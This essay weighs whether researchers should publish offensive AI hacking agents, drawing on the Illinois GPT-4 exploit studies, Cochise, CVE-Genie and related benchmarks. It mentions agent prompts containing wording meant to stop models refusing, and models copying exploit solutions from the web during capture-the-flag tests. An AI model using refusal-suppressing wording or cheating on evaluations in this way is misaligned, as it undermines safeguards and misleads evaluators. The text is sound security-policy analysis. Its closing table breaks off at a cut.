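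Assuming that attackers already have AI hacking agents is sensible when planning a defence, because a network owner loses little by preparing for capable attackers. But the assumption justifies publishing only if it is true of most people who would misuse a released agent, not just of a few skilled groups. Rohlf supported it in 2024 by arguing that tools already existed to automate every stage of an attack, which does not show that criminals had agents.

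The premise has since become easier to defend. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer think anyone can limit AI's offensive abilities to benign users. Their assessment concerns models, though, and a criminal with a capable model may still lack a good scaffold.

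Rohlf also worried about the effect of claims nobody can check. In both reviews he wrote that publishing such research without the data reinforces a "false narrative" that AI models are dangerous for cybersecurity and need controls. In April he denied the danger only for the models of that time, but that denial has held up poorly. Uren quotes the same agencies warning in June 2026 that AI is accelerating the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats.

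His point about evidence does not depend on that denial. In their February paper, Fang and colleagues urged the developers of both open and closed models to consider their release policies carefully. Adams reports that Kang had spoken to policymakers and congressional staff and hoped the work would inform their decisions. Rohlf's case is most persuasive here, because researchers who use a result to argue for restrictions on other people's products owe those people a way to check it, even if the result is correct.

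Secrecy did not cause all the confusion. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, *GPT-4 Demonstrated Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities* (2024), described the flaws tested in the April paper as zero-day vulnerabilities. The paper's title used the correct term, so publishing the prompts would not have prevented the mistake.

Both reviews reflect a broader belief that AI will help defenders more than attackers. In April, Rohlf put the difference at "orders of magnitude" but offered no measurement. In October, Rohlf (2024) was more cautious in *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, saying the benefit was not guaranteed because defences work only if people adopt them and AI might open up more targets than it secures.

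In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe credits Rohlf with the basic argument and adds that people raised similar fears about encryption in the 1990s, and about Metasploit, fuzzing and Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hacking tools. Saxe writes that those who said openness helps defenders won the argument each time because they were right. This history shows that the profession has long lived with public attack tools, but not how much crime those tools made possible. Saxe was also arguing about access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with far more defensive uses than one research agent's prompt.

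### What Happe and Cito released

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, released an early version of Cochise as open source. Their ethics statement, only a few sentences long, cites "community consensus" in favour of open-source release and adds that open security tools improve everyone's security in the end.

Neither Happe and Cito nor Rohlf cites a survey to establish this consensus. Happe and Cito's later audit found that only half the teams released anything, but very few gave security reasons for holding back. This suggests that teams differ in practice but rarely dispute the consensus openly.

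The agent attacks a practice network called Game of Active Directory, named after the Microsoft system that many organizations use to manage accounts and permissions. It has five Windows servers and some simulated users. The agent starts from a machine inside the network, like an intruder who has already got past the outer defences. Using two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, the agent took over at least one account in each of six two-hour runs and five different accounts in total. Model fees averaged about $17 per account. More than a third of the agent's commands were invalid.

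Happe and Cito later extended the tests to five combinations of models. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026), a replication report with the same title as the original paper, lists the material they released.

| Material | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Agent code, including the prompts | See how the agent works, run it, change it or connect another model |
| Logs of the test runs | Check each reported break-in, command by command |
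| Analysis scripts and a replay tool | Recalculate costs and other figures, or watch an old run without executing its commands |
| A ready-made attacking machine, with instructions for building the practice network | Repeat the experiment from the beginning |

The package includes the version of the agent that produced the published results. Its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the code and data.

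The logs let a reader check whether a model used passwords it had memorised. The practice network is public, so a model might have seen its passwords during training. Happe and Cito searched the logs for break-ins that did not follow from anything the agent had discovered and found none, and a sceptic can repeat that search. Rohlf similarly thought the April agent had probably found ready-made exploits through web search, and logs like these could have shown whether it had.

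Repeating the whole experiment is harder. The practice network takes two to three hours to install, and Happe and Cito cannot distribute finished copies because Microsoft's trial licences expire after 180 days. One Microsoft component had already become unavailable, so they removed it from the installation. They also advise rebuilding the network after every run, because the agent damages it. The commercial models may be withdrawn, but one of the five combinations uses the open-weight model Qwen3, so a reader can rerun that part on rented hardware.

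In their newer release, Happe and Cito ran Cochise with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each model took over the entire practice network in three of five runs, at an average of $0.11 per account for Gemini and $0.74 for Claude. The code had changed since 2025, so better and cheaper models do not account for the whole drop from $17. Still, a public agent lets outsiders track how quickly the danger is growing, though it also gives them a much cheaper way to break into networks.

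Happe and Cito acknowledge that readable code also helps malicious users, but argue that such users typically rely on off-the-shelf tools rather than build their own, so the release should mainly benefit researchers and defenders. That argument weakens as agents like Cochise become off-the-shelf tools. The developers of PentestGPT, another hacking agent, had used an earlier version of Cochise for comparison. Happe and Cito could not yet report that any independent team had adopted the new version when they published it.

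Happe and Cito gave a more specific defence of openness for an earlier project, HackingBuddyGPT, an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on Linux machines. According to its *Ethics* page, attackers already use language models, so nobody can contain the threat, and defenders can only gain from understanding it. The project therefore released its benchmarks, prototypes and logs. The page also says that models small enough to run locally, without a provider's safeguards, were not yet good enough for this kind of attack, but that reassurance holds only until such models improve.

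People can support openness without sharing Rohlf's low estimate of the danger. Heelan says in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that he would rather people waste effort preparing for automated attacks than face them unprepared. He published the code, a detailed write-up and the raw output of agents that had written exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript.

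### Kang's remark about obscurity

Kang told The Register in April 2024 that "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers' ignorance for protection, was not tenable. His group was withholding its prompts at the time, so a critic could fairly ask why his objection did not apply to the prompts too.

Maruccia's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* reports that the remark was about the idea that security organizations could hinder agents by publishing less detail about vulnerabilities. Kang doubted that this would work and preferred regular software updates. The article gets the type of flaw wrong, however.

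The distinction between an advisory and a hacking agent's prompt is reasonable, because owners need the advisory to patch but don't need the prompt. The advisory tells them which product and version has a flaw. If publishers cut the details, owners lose protection, while a skilled attacker may still find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software.

The group's April agent, which Fang and colleagues built, rarely succeeded without the public descriptions, so hiding advisories would have severely hindered it. Kang still opposed hiding them because he prioritized patching. His position makes sense if the test is whether secrecy hurts defenders more than it hurts attackers. By that test, someone can publish advisories and withhold prompts without contradiction.

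But obscurity also fails if attackers work out the secret for themselves. In this respect, a secret prompt is little safer than a secret advisory, because a competent attacker could probably have written a substitute from the outline in the April paper. The distinction between prompts and advisories also doesn't justify the paper's other omissions. For example, the group did not publish success rates for each target, which would have helped an attacker very little.

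OpenAI's request may explain the policy on prompts better than any belief in security through obscurity. The request still left the group in an awkward position with defenders. Fang and colleagues concluded the April paper by urging the security community to think about how to use agents in its defences, but readers who took that advice first had to build their own.

### Whether defenders need a working attack agent

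Rohlf wrote in his April review that good defence "never relies on knowledge of the exploit or tool an attacker is using", which counts against his own case. If he is right, defenders should install patches, restrict permissions and watch for intruders whatever the attacker has, and publishing a prompt would not change that. Kang also told Dark Reading that he was not sure the group's case studies would help anyone stop attacks.

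A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, makes a more general version of this objection. It argues that AI's ability to find flaws will eventually favour defenders, while its ability to exploit them favours attackers, with one exception. The April agent was good at exploiting flaws that other people had found but poor at finding flaws itself, so by this argument it mostly favours attackers.

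Defenders say they have some uses for such agents, most obviously testing their own systems. Happe and Cito note that ordinary scanners list weaknesses but do not combine them into an attack. Their agent searched shared folders and found the login details in one script whenever it analysed that script. Testing firms typically charge $100 to $300 an hour, while a two-hour run of the 2025 agent cost about $23 in model fees. Happe and Cito hope that cheap agents will make testing affordable for small companies and non-profits.

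The number of possible users depends on who counts as a defender. Rohlf (2025), in *The definition of cyber "defense"*, objects that policy discussions often count only the teams that monitor live systems and respond to incidents as defenders. He would add the engineers who write software and look for flaws in it before release. For them, attacking a test copy of their own product is normal work.

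Cochise is not ready for most of these people. Happe and Cito describe the newer release as a research tool rather than an operational one, and a small charity cannot rebuild its only network after each test. Testing also doesn't necessarily require a public release, since a specialist firm could run an agent for a client.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that defenders must develop offensive AI skills. It says that defenders could until now assume skilled labour was too scarce for attackers to tailor attacks to thousands of targets. With agents, an attacker can try thousands of targets and profit even from a low success rate, and safeguards fail against someone who controls an open-weight model. This is a good reason for defenders to build attack agents, but a weaker reason for each team to publish the agents it builds.

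Hugging Face argues in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that attackers share techniques, so organizations that work in isolation with proprietary tools will not keep up. The company runs a platform for sharing AI models and has a commercial interest in openness, but it is right that working in isolation duplicates effort.

Published logs could also help defenders recognize an agent's attacks. HackingBuddyGPT offers its logs partly so that defenders can learn to tell a language model's behaviour from a human's. A high rate of malformed commands might be one clue, though probably a short-lived one as models improve. The Cochise logs record the agent's commands and the replies, but not what the target's alarm system would have detected. To find that out, a defender has to run the agent against a monitored network, which requires working code. Neither project reports that anyone has built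 a detector from its logs, so this benefit is plausible but undemonstrated.

The case for publishing is stronger when defenders are deciding which warnings to believe. Saxe describes security staff who are too busy to address anything beyond the most obvious risks. A reported success rate of 87% is a reason to move one risk ahead of the others, but defenders first need to know whether the agent worked out the attacks or copied them, and whether the targets resemble their own systems. They could learn much of this from logs and a description of the targets, without a working program, but the logs would usually reveal the prompt as well.

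## Whether withholding keeps anything from attackers

Withholding a hacking agent protects people only if attackers do worse without it. An attacker who can't get one agent will look for another or try to build one, so what matters is how much better the withheld agent is than the best substitute that attacker could find or build. The Illinois papers did not make this comparison, but their results put some limits on the answer for 2024, and later studies show how much it has changed.

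### Cheap code and valuable instructions in 2024

The April 2024 agent looks cheap to rebuild. Fang and colleagues wrote it in 91 lines of code using LangChain, a public library for agents, with a prompt of only 1,056 tokens. Even a short prompt can take many failed versions to get right, but testing those versions was cheap too. An average run cost $3.52, so five attempts at each of the 15 flaws would have cost about $264 per version. Ten versions would have cost about $2,640, plus the work of setting up practice targets. A criminal gang could easily afford that, but a curious teenager probably wouldn't bother.

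The February study suggests the opposite. Fang and colleagues ran an *ablation*, a test in which researchers remove parts of a system to see how much each one contributes. They tried the GPT-4 agent with and without its six reference documents, and with and without its detailed prompt. The agent kept its software tools and its memory of earlier steps throughout, because it could not have attacked a website without them. Removing both the documents and the detailed prompt cut its success rate from 73% to 13%, or from 11 flaws to two. The older GPT-3.5 had managed one flaw with both, so removing the text reduced GPT-4's performance about as much as replacing it with GPT-3.5.

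The line count shows that a competent programmer could have reproduced the agent's code in an afternoon, but the ablation shows that the resulting program might still have hacked poorly. This is the best evidence that the group was right to worry about its prompt and documents, and it also suggests that withholding the code achieved little.

However, secrecy kept less from attackers than the drop from 73% to 13% suggests, because few serious attackers would have run the agent with no documents and no detailed prompt. Removing the documents alone hurt performance more than removing the detailed prompt alone, and the researchers had taken all six documents unmodified from the public web. An attacker could have searched for similar material using the published topics, which were web hacking in general and three common kinds of attack.

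With the documents restored, the attacker would still have lacked the detailed prompt. Without it, the agent failed on both of the hard flaws it had exploited and on most of the five medium ones. Withholding the prompt therefore keeps roughly those attacks from an attacker, minus any the attacker could recover by writing another prompt from the paper's outline.

The most valuable text in the April study, the descriptions of the flaws, was already public. Fang and colleagues found that without these descriptions, the agent still identified the right flaw in a third of cases but could rarely exploit it. Rohlf found public exploits for most of the targets, and an attacker could use those without an agent.

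### How much the models now do by themselves

These results depend on GPT-4, which needed instructions to be creative and to persevere. If newer models do both without such instructions, a prompt that includes them would help an attacker less.

Happe and colleagues reported that Cochise improved 16- to 25-fold with newer models, but the published results give a range of about 17- to 42-fold. In 2025, Happe and Cito's agent took over an average of 1.8 accounts in each two-hour run, or 0.9 per hour. In the newer release, they report averages of 15.8 accounts per hour with Gemini 3 Flash and 37.8 with Claude Opus 4.7. Both of these averages come from only five runs, which varied widely.

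Accounts per hour can also jump suddenly after a single successful step, because an agent that gains control of a server managing part of the network can copy the login details of every user stored there. A simpler comparison still shows a large improvement. The 2025 agent never took more than three accounts in a run, while with the newer release, both models took over at least one of the network's three sections in every run and all three in most runs.

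It is less certain how much of this improvement comes from the models rather than the revised code, because Happe and Cito do not report running the new code with the old models. The scaffold has 630 lines, compared with 1,822 for the core of PentestGPT and between about 4,900 and 9,100 for two other research agents, Incalmo and CAI. So small a program seems unlikely to account for most of a 17-fold improvement, which suggests that the models matter more. But the February prompt was also short, and it made a large difference.

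The practice network may also be too easy to show what a good scaffold can add. Happe and Cito compare it to the badly maintained network of a small or medium-sized company and say it leaves little room to measure further progress. Once a minimal scaffold can take over the whole network, a better one can only be faster or cheaper. A hardened network with active defenders might show a difference between them.

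Other developers still expect elaborate scaffolds to improve results. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes NeuroSploit, a system for attacking the same practice network. It keeps a permanent map of what it has discovered and backs out of approaches that take too long. The paper claims broader coverage than Cochise because its tests include 14 categories of technique and seven multi-step attacks, but broader tests don't show a higher success rate. The paper also describes Cochise as having compromised individual accounts, which fits the 2025 version but not the release that took over the whole network.

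Evidence from a real organization's network is more persuasive. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* reports on ARTEMIS, an agent that starts helper agents whenever a scan turns up something interesting. It ran up to eight helpers at once and nearly three on average. In a ten-hour test, it was the only participant, human or AI, still finding and submitting flaws after eight and a half hours. OpenAI's general coding agent Codex, running GPT-5, had stopped by then. ARTEMIS's purpose-built scaffold seems to have given it this endurance, which is useful on a large network because there is always another machine to try. But endurance isn't a direct measure of how many flaws an agent finds.

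### Rebuilding exploits from public records

Three studies from 2026 come closer to testing what an attacker could make from public material. In each, agents reproduce known flaws by creating a *proof of concept*, an input or short program that triggers the flaw.

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) built *CVE-Genie* to assemble large collections of flaws for defensive research. Given a CVE entry, the system collects the software's source code and any linked patch or security notice. It then rebuilds the vulnerable software, writes an exploit, and writes a separate program to check that the exploit works. At most stages, one agent does the work and a second criticizes it.

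In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the Linux *kernel*, the central program that controls everything else on the machine. Their agent received only the patch for a flaw and had to work out the flaw from it. The agent could read the source code, run the last unpatched version in a virtual machine and examine its memory, but could not search the internet.

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents the least help. Each agent received only the CVE number for a flaw in *firmware*, the built-in software of devices such as routers, and had to find everything else itself.

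| | Ullah and colleagues | Pu and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 841, in open-source software | 100, in the Linux kernel | 30, in device firmware |
| Scaffold | Several specialized agents | OpenAI's Codex coding agent with extra tools for the kernel | OpenCode, a general coding agent |
| Models | o3 and o4-mini | GPT-5.1 Codex Max and GPT-5.1 Codex | Five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
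| Successes | 428 (51%) | 56 with the stronger setting, 47 with the weaker | 8 of 150 pairings of a flaw with a model (5%) |
| What counted as success | An exploit that passed the system's own checks | A crash of the kernel | Triggering the flaw in the real firmware |

The successful reproductions were cheap. Ullah and colleagues spent an average of $2.77 per CVE. They cite an earlier project in which 43 experts needed more than 3,600 hours to reproduce 368 Linux flaws by hand, or nearly ten hours each. Pu and colleagues' stronger setting took 19 minutes and cost about $4 per flaw, including the failures. When they kept rerunning the failed cases, they reproduced a total of 64 of the 100 flaws.

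This speed matters because a patch reveals the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. Pu and colleagues note that Linux patches often take dozens of days to reach systems such as Ubuntu and Android, and sometimes more than half a year. During that time, an attacker with a similar agent could try to exploit the flaw behind every new kernel patch. Withholding a 2024 prompt for exploiting published flaws does nothing to prevent this.

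But triggering a flaw is only the start of most attacks. A kernel crash can disable a machine, but an attacker who wants to control it has much more work to do. In the CVE-Genie paper's main worked example, success likewise means that a program stops with an error. Many of the 428 successes may therefore be less useful to a criminal than readers would expect from the word "exploit".

About half of the 841 CVEs already came with a proof of concept or details of how to exploit the flaw, so the system could adapt and test what someone else had published. Ullah and colleagues checked how much this help mattered by removing it for 15 CVEs. The system still reproduced 11 without the security notices, 10 without the patches and 9 from the short CVE description alone. They had chosen these 15 because the system reproduced them reliably with full information, so it would probably do much worse on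 typical CVEs with only the description.

### Where a scaffold still made the difference

Ullah and colleagues also used those 15 CVEs to test their scaffold, removing different parts and counting how many flaws the system could still reproduce. The result is the strongest evidence here for withholding a scaffold.

| Version of the system | Flaws reproduced, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 15 |
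| Without the agent that plans the software set-up | 13 |
| Without the agent that organizes the public information | 9 |
| Without the critics | 8 |
| Without feedback between attempts | 5 |
| One agent doing everything | 0 |

The single agent had the same tools but failed even with o3, the best of the tested models at writing exploits. Someone with the model but not the scaffold would also have failed.

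That gap would probably be narrower for a real attacker. The complete system's perfect score results from how the researchers chose the flaws, so only the drops from it are informative. The single agent also had to do work an attacker could sometimes skip, such as installing an old version of the software and writing a program to check the exploit, and its model, o3, dates from 2025. In Pu and colleagues' study, ordinary code prepared the vulnerable machine and a single agent with a newer model did the rest, succeeding on more than half of a set of very difficult flaws. The two studies used different targets and models, so they can't show how much the newer model helped, but they do show that a single agent can often succeed once someone has prepared the target.

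In the firmware tests, which lacked that preparation, the agents had to find the right version of the firmware and run it without the device it was made for. In 45% of runs they built a simulation of the flaw instead of reproducing it in the real firmware. All eight successes involved the same five flaws. An attacker may not have to work without the device, because anyone can buy a router and test attacks on it. He and colleagues used the same general scaffold throughout, so their results don't show how much a specialized one would have helped.

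Anyone rebuilding a research agent can also start from a better base than in 2024, because ordinary coding agents already handle the model's replies, run its commands and return the output. Pu and colleagues built their agent on Codex, and according to Happe and Cito, PentestGPT now runs on Anthropic's Claude Code. That leaves only the specialized part on top to withhold, and in some cases this is public too. Ullah and colleagues released their code, the reproduced flaws and their agents' full logs.

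### Whether attackers use what researchers release

Even if attackers could build their own agents, they might prefer to download one. The record of misuse suggests that some do.

Happe and colleagues reviewed reports in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe abuse of their models. Most attackers used the models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, writing malicious software and deceiving people. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were beginning to look into automated break-ins, and two cases in July 2026 went further.

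One was an attack on Thailand's finance ministry. Happe and colleagues write that someone used an open-source scaffold to hack it autonomously. According to the headline of the article they cite, from the security news site BleepingComputer, the tool was the Hermes AI agent. The other was JadePuffer, which they call the first documented *ransomware* operation carried out entirely by a language model. Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Their wording suggests that JadePuffer also ran on an open-source scaffold, but they don't say so explicitly.

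The Thai case shows that at least one attacker used a freely available agent against a government. This counts against the idea that criminals ignore open tools because they already have better ones. It does not show that keeping the agent private would have prevented the attack. That depends on whether the attacker could have used another agent, and whether ordinary hacking tools would also have worked against the ministry's systems. Happe and colleagues mention the attack in half a sentence and address neither point. They also don't say whether the agent's developers designed it for hacking. If it was a general assistant, a rule against releasing hacking agents would not have covered it.

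JadePuffer is even weaker evidence, because it shows that a model can run an entire extortion scheme but not that the criminals depended on anything a researcher had published.

The worms Culp described in 2001 leave a similar gap. Comparing flaws that have public exploits with flaws that don't would not fill it, because researchers and criminals tend to be interested in the same flaws. Tracking attacks on a single flaw before and after someone publishes an exploit would be better, though the publicity itself can attract attackers.

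This kind of research is even harder to do on agents. A published exploit often leaves a recognizable pattern in the victim's logs, but an agent may run different commands each time. The victim might never learn that an agent was involved, or which scaffold it used. So a lack of crimes traced to research agents would be only weak evidence that releasing them is safe.

Release could also increase attacks by people who can already carry them out. A free agent could save an experienced criminal a week of work, and the criminal might spend that week attacking more victims. None of the cases above shows how large this effect is. It is probably the more realistic worry with skilled attackers, whereas the worry with beginners is that they would not attack at all without the agent.

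### Old prompts and new scaffolds

In 2024, withholding the Illinois prompts probably kept something from beginners. They would have had to write their own prompt for a model that performed poorly without a good one, and few working examples were available. Withholding protected less against anyone willing to spend a few thousand dollars on testing.

Little of that protection is likely to remain. Cochise, including its prompts, is public and works with much better models. Happe and colleagues note that people without expertise can now ask a language model to write hacking tools for them, so having to write 91 lines of code is no longer much of a barrier. The old material may not suit newer models, judging by the Illinois team's slightly worse results with o3.

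The old prompts include statements meant to stop the model from refusing, and these may still deserve caution. If that wording still works on current models, it could help people who have no interest in the rest of the agent. The group could remove those lines and publish everything else.

Withholding is easier to justify when a new scaffold clearly outperforms public ones, which the CVE-Genie ablation shows can happen. Before deciding what to release, researchers could test for this by running the same model on the same targets with their own scaffold and with a simple public one. If the results are close, an attacker gains little from the new code. If the simple scaffold achieves almost nothing, releasing the new one could help attackers substantially, especially if it works with open-weight models that no provider can switch off.

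Happe and Cito expect models to need less scaffolding as they improve, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison when a new generation of models comes out. A scaffold that was worth withholding in the spring might offer no advantage by the autumn, and there would then be no security reason to keep it private.

How much withholding keeps from attackers also depends on whether a tool's advantage lies in its code or in an idea. Someone copying CVE-Genie from its description would have to work out how to instruct several agents and catch their mistakes. ARTEMIS starts a helper for each promising lead, and a capable coding agent could probably build a version of that feature from a one-sentence description.

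## What outsiders cannot check without the prompts, code and traces

In the April 2024 study of one-day vulnerabilities, the GPT-4 agent that Fang and colleagues tested exploited 13 of 15 flaws (87%) with the CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. The agent had a web search tool, a browser, a command terminal, a file editor and a program for running code. Without the prompts, code and traces, readers cannot tell whether it worked out the attacks from the descriptions or looked up attacks that other people had already written.

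Defenders would respond differently to an agent that needs ready-made exploits than to one that can work from descriptions of flaws alone. The first mainly threatens systems with flaws that already have exploits, so owners could patch those flaws first. The second threatens systems with any flaw in the public catalogue as soon as its entry appears.

### Rohlf's technical objection

Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. The US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to all of these exploits, and its entry for a flaw was often the first result on Google, so an agent with a search tool would have had little trouble finding them. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had served as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" that combined existing material, and that the study did not show the model could write exploits itself.

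Rohlf also gave GPT-4 one of the descriptions, apparently the one for the flaw in container software, and nothing else. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a technical detail that the public exploits contain. This was one informal try at one flaw, and an agent with a terminal might have found the missing detail by experiment. A proper test would give the agent all the descriptions and cut off its internet access.

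The group's own test without descriptions is no substitute for the prompts, code and traces, because it cannot show whether the agent worked out the attacks itself or looked up exploits. Removing the descriptions took away both the information it would need to work out an attack and the name it would need to search for an exploit, so a steep fall like the one from 87% to 7% would be expected either way.

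Copying an exploit from the web would not have been trivial, because an agent still has to find the right page, adapt the attack to its target and carry it out. The nine other models that Fang and colleagues tested all scored zero even though the same exploits were online. An attacker may not care whether the agent copied the exploit or wrote it, but the difference matters to anyone trying to predict which flaws agents will exploit next.

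Readers also cannot tell whether the agents saw the source code of the software they attacked. Rohlf pointed out that the April paper is unclear on this point. In an example attack in the February paper, the agent read source code, and Rohlf inferred that the models could see how the test websites worked. Site owners rarely publish their custom code, so such access could make the test easier than a real attack. Rohlf also had to guess what the researchers meant by a "function call", the unit in which they counted the agent's actions. Readers could probably have answered both questions from a single trace.

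### How many successes are in doubt

If 11 of the 15 targets had public exploits, four did not. The agent failed on two targets, so it succeeded on at least two of the four for which Rohlf found no exploit, and on all four if both failures were elsewhere. That is 13% to 27% of the 15 targets. Its other nine to eleven successes were on targets with a public exploit.

Rohlf's notes on individual targets narrow this range. He did not mark exactly which 11 he counted, but these five are the ones that could affect the result:

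| Target | What Rohlf found | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Peering Manager | No public exploit | Succeeded |
| ACIDRain, an attack on online shops | Not on the list of exploits; a 2017 academic paper describes the attack | Succeeded |
| The second of two similar WordPress flaws | Unclear, possibly a duplicate of the first | Succeeded |
| Iris | Only a note that the agent failed | Failed |
| Hertzbeat | An example attack in the Chinese-language advisory | Failed |

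The Hertzbeat advisory contains an example attack, so at most one of the two failures can be among the four targets without an exploit. Three or four of the successes were therefore on targets without an exploit, or 20% to 27% of the 15 targets.

Peering Manager is the best evidence for the group's interpretation. Its CVE entry dates from March 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended, and Rohlf found no exploit for it. The other two successes in the table are less convincing. GPT-4 may have learned about ACIDRain from the academic paper during training, and if the second WordPress flaw is a duplicate, the exploit for the first would have worked on it too.

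None of this shows that the agent copied anything. It may have had access to an exploit and never looked for it. Some exploits may also have appeared after the tests, since four of the CVE entries date from mid-March 2024 and Rohlf published his review on 21 April. But he may have missed some exploits, which would lower the minimum further.

The agent's failure on Hertzbeat is slight evidence against copying, because an agent that simply ran whatever it found should have succeeded there. Fang and colleagues suggest that the advisory's Chinese text confused GPT-4, but Rohlf easily got GPT-4 to explain it in detail.

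Evidence from other tests is also mixed. Across 40 capture-the-flag tasks, CAISI's logs showed three cases of copied solutions for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for nine other models, including GPT-4o, a later relative of GPT-4. So a model with internet access does not always copy. But those models had to find the shortcut on their own, whereas the April agent had a search tool and a CVE description to use as a query. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) added web search to an existing hacking agent and confirmed that cheating was a practical problem on public capture-the-flag tests. It now draws its tasks from live competitions.

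Looking up an exploit may not have been against the rules. CyberScoop reports that AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task or breaks the rules. The April researchers gave their agent the search tool, so the agent was probably allowed to use it, but only the prompt would show whether they set any limits.

### What the missing records would show

The traces would largely settle how much the agent relied on other people's exploits. In the experiment with descriptions, it made five attempts at each of 15 flaws, and 30 of the 75 runs (40%) succeeded. It took an average of 24.3 actions per run, or only about 1,800 in total. One person could read them all in a few days and list every search the agent made and every page it opened. The list would show how many of the 13 successes, counted by flaw, relied on someone else's exploit, and so where the share of unaided successes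 lies between the minimum of 20% and the reported 87%.

Traces show only what an agent did. An agent that copied an exploit from its search results might have written its own if it had found none. To measure what the agent could do without that help, someone would have to rerun it with the search tool switched off, which requires the code and prompt.

Even the success rate for each target would help. Without it, the targets with no public exploit could account for anywhere from 3 to 20 of the 30 successful attempts. Fang and colleagues published the average number of actions for each target, but those figures are consistent with both explanations. Peering Manager took 14.4 actions on average, while some targets with public exploits took fewer and others took more. In one successful WordPress attack, the agent spent 70 of its 100 steps navigating the site, which an agent with a copied exploit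 would also have had to do.

Results for each target would also clear up an odd figure. Fang and colleagues report that without the descriptions, the agent still identified 55.6% of the flaws newer than its training data. There were 11 such flaws, and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%. The researchers may have divided by nine, the number of newer flaws the agent could exploit with the descriptions, since five out of nine is 55.6%. This possible error does not affect the 87% figure, but nobody outside the group can correct it with confidence.

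### What the group has said since

The Illinois group does not appear to have answered Rohlf directly. Around the time the April paper appeared, Kang told The Register that such agents can follow links in CVE descriptions for more information. Maruccia reports that GPT-4 needed the information behind those links. If the agent could also follow links from the database entries, it could have reached the exploits without typing a search. This makes copying easier to imagine but does not show that it happened.

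The group comes closest to replying in its later paper on teams of agents, where Zhu and colleagues write that they "manually ensured" the agents did not search for the vulnerabilities, through search engines or otherwise. That sentence was already in the March 2025 revision. Zhu and colleagues do not explain whether they blocked searches or checked the logs afterwards, and without traces a reader has to trust that the method worked.

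For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also reran the April agent on their own set of 14 flaws, four of which had been in the April study. Given descriptions of the flaws, it exploited about three-quarters of them within five attempts. If the ban on web searches applied to this agent too, it could probably have achieved most of the April result without searching. But it is unclear whether the ban did apply, and this time the researchers told the agent which part of each website was vulnerable.

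In the same comparison, the agent without descriptions exploited about 21% of the flaws, three times its April rate. The new flaws may have been easier, since all of them were in web software. The researchers may also have used a different release of GPT-4 or changed the agent between the two studies. An outsider cannot tell these explanations apart.

The flaw in Heelan's QuickJS experiment had no public exploits to copy, so the agents had to develop their attacks by reading source code, debugging, and trial and error. A sceptic can check this in the raw output.

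### Why a failed re-implementation proves little

An outsider who doubts the 87% could build a new agent and try it on the same flaws, but a failure might only mean that the new prompt was worse than the original. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this problem can be. Suppose a reader thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Without the original prompt, a true claim fails to replicate half the time, and a false claim fails 90% of the time. The probability that the claim is true after a failed replication is then

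(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 36%.

The failure has lowered the reader's belief only from 50% to 36%. If the original prompt reduced a true claim's chance of failing to 5%, while a false claim still failed 90% of the time, a failure would lower that belief from 50% to 5%.

| | Without the original prompt | With the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance that a true claim fails to replicate | 50% | 5% |
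| Assumed chance that a false claim fails to replicate | 90% | 90% |
| Belief in the claim after a failure | 36% | 5% |
| Belief in the claim after a success | 83% | 90% |

On these assumptions, withholding the prompt makes little difference to what a reader learns from a successful replication, but it removes most of what they would learn from a failed one. About five independent failures without the prompt would lower belief in the original result as much as one failure with it. Real failures would not be fully independent, because every team would be missing the same prompt.

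The 50% chance that a replication fails even when the claim is true is a guess, but a high failure rate is plausible for these agents. The February agent did poorly without its detailed prompt and documents, and the group blamed the prompt for another team's weaker result. That explanation may well be correct, but supporters of almost any claim could say the same about a failed replication.

The calculation also depends on which claim is being tested. Suppose the claim is that GPT-4 can exploit most of these flaws without ready-made exploits. The original code, with web search switched on, might reach 87% again even if the claim is false. If the rerun would fail only 20% of the time when the claim is false, a success raises belief in the claim from 50% to just 54%. To test the claim, an outsider needs the traces, or the code with the search tool removed.

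Without the code, outsiders may also be unable to tell when a result is too low. The agent failed on Iris because it could not work the site's menus. Rohlf suspected that a better connection to a web browser would solve this, but he could not test it without the code. If he was right, the same model could have scored above 87% with a small fix.

### Prompts and model versions in other security research

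These weaknesses are common in research on language models and security. *Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz and colleagues, checked 72 papers from eight leading conferences for nine pitfalls, including poisoned training data, unreliable automatic labels and inputs too long for the model to read in full. Two members of a team of 15 read each paper separately, then discussed their differences and referred 25 of the 648 judgements to a larger group. Initial agreement between readers was only moderate, averaging 0.55 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

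Every paper in the sample had at least one pitfall, and researchers acknowledged only about 16% of the pitfalls in their own work. The counts include papers where a pitfall was partly or probably present. The Illinois preprints were not in the sample, but four of the pitfalls are relevant to the April study.

| Pitfall | Papers affected, out of 72 | Papers that discussed it | Relevance to the April study |
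|---|---|---|---|
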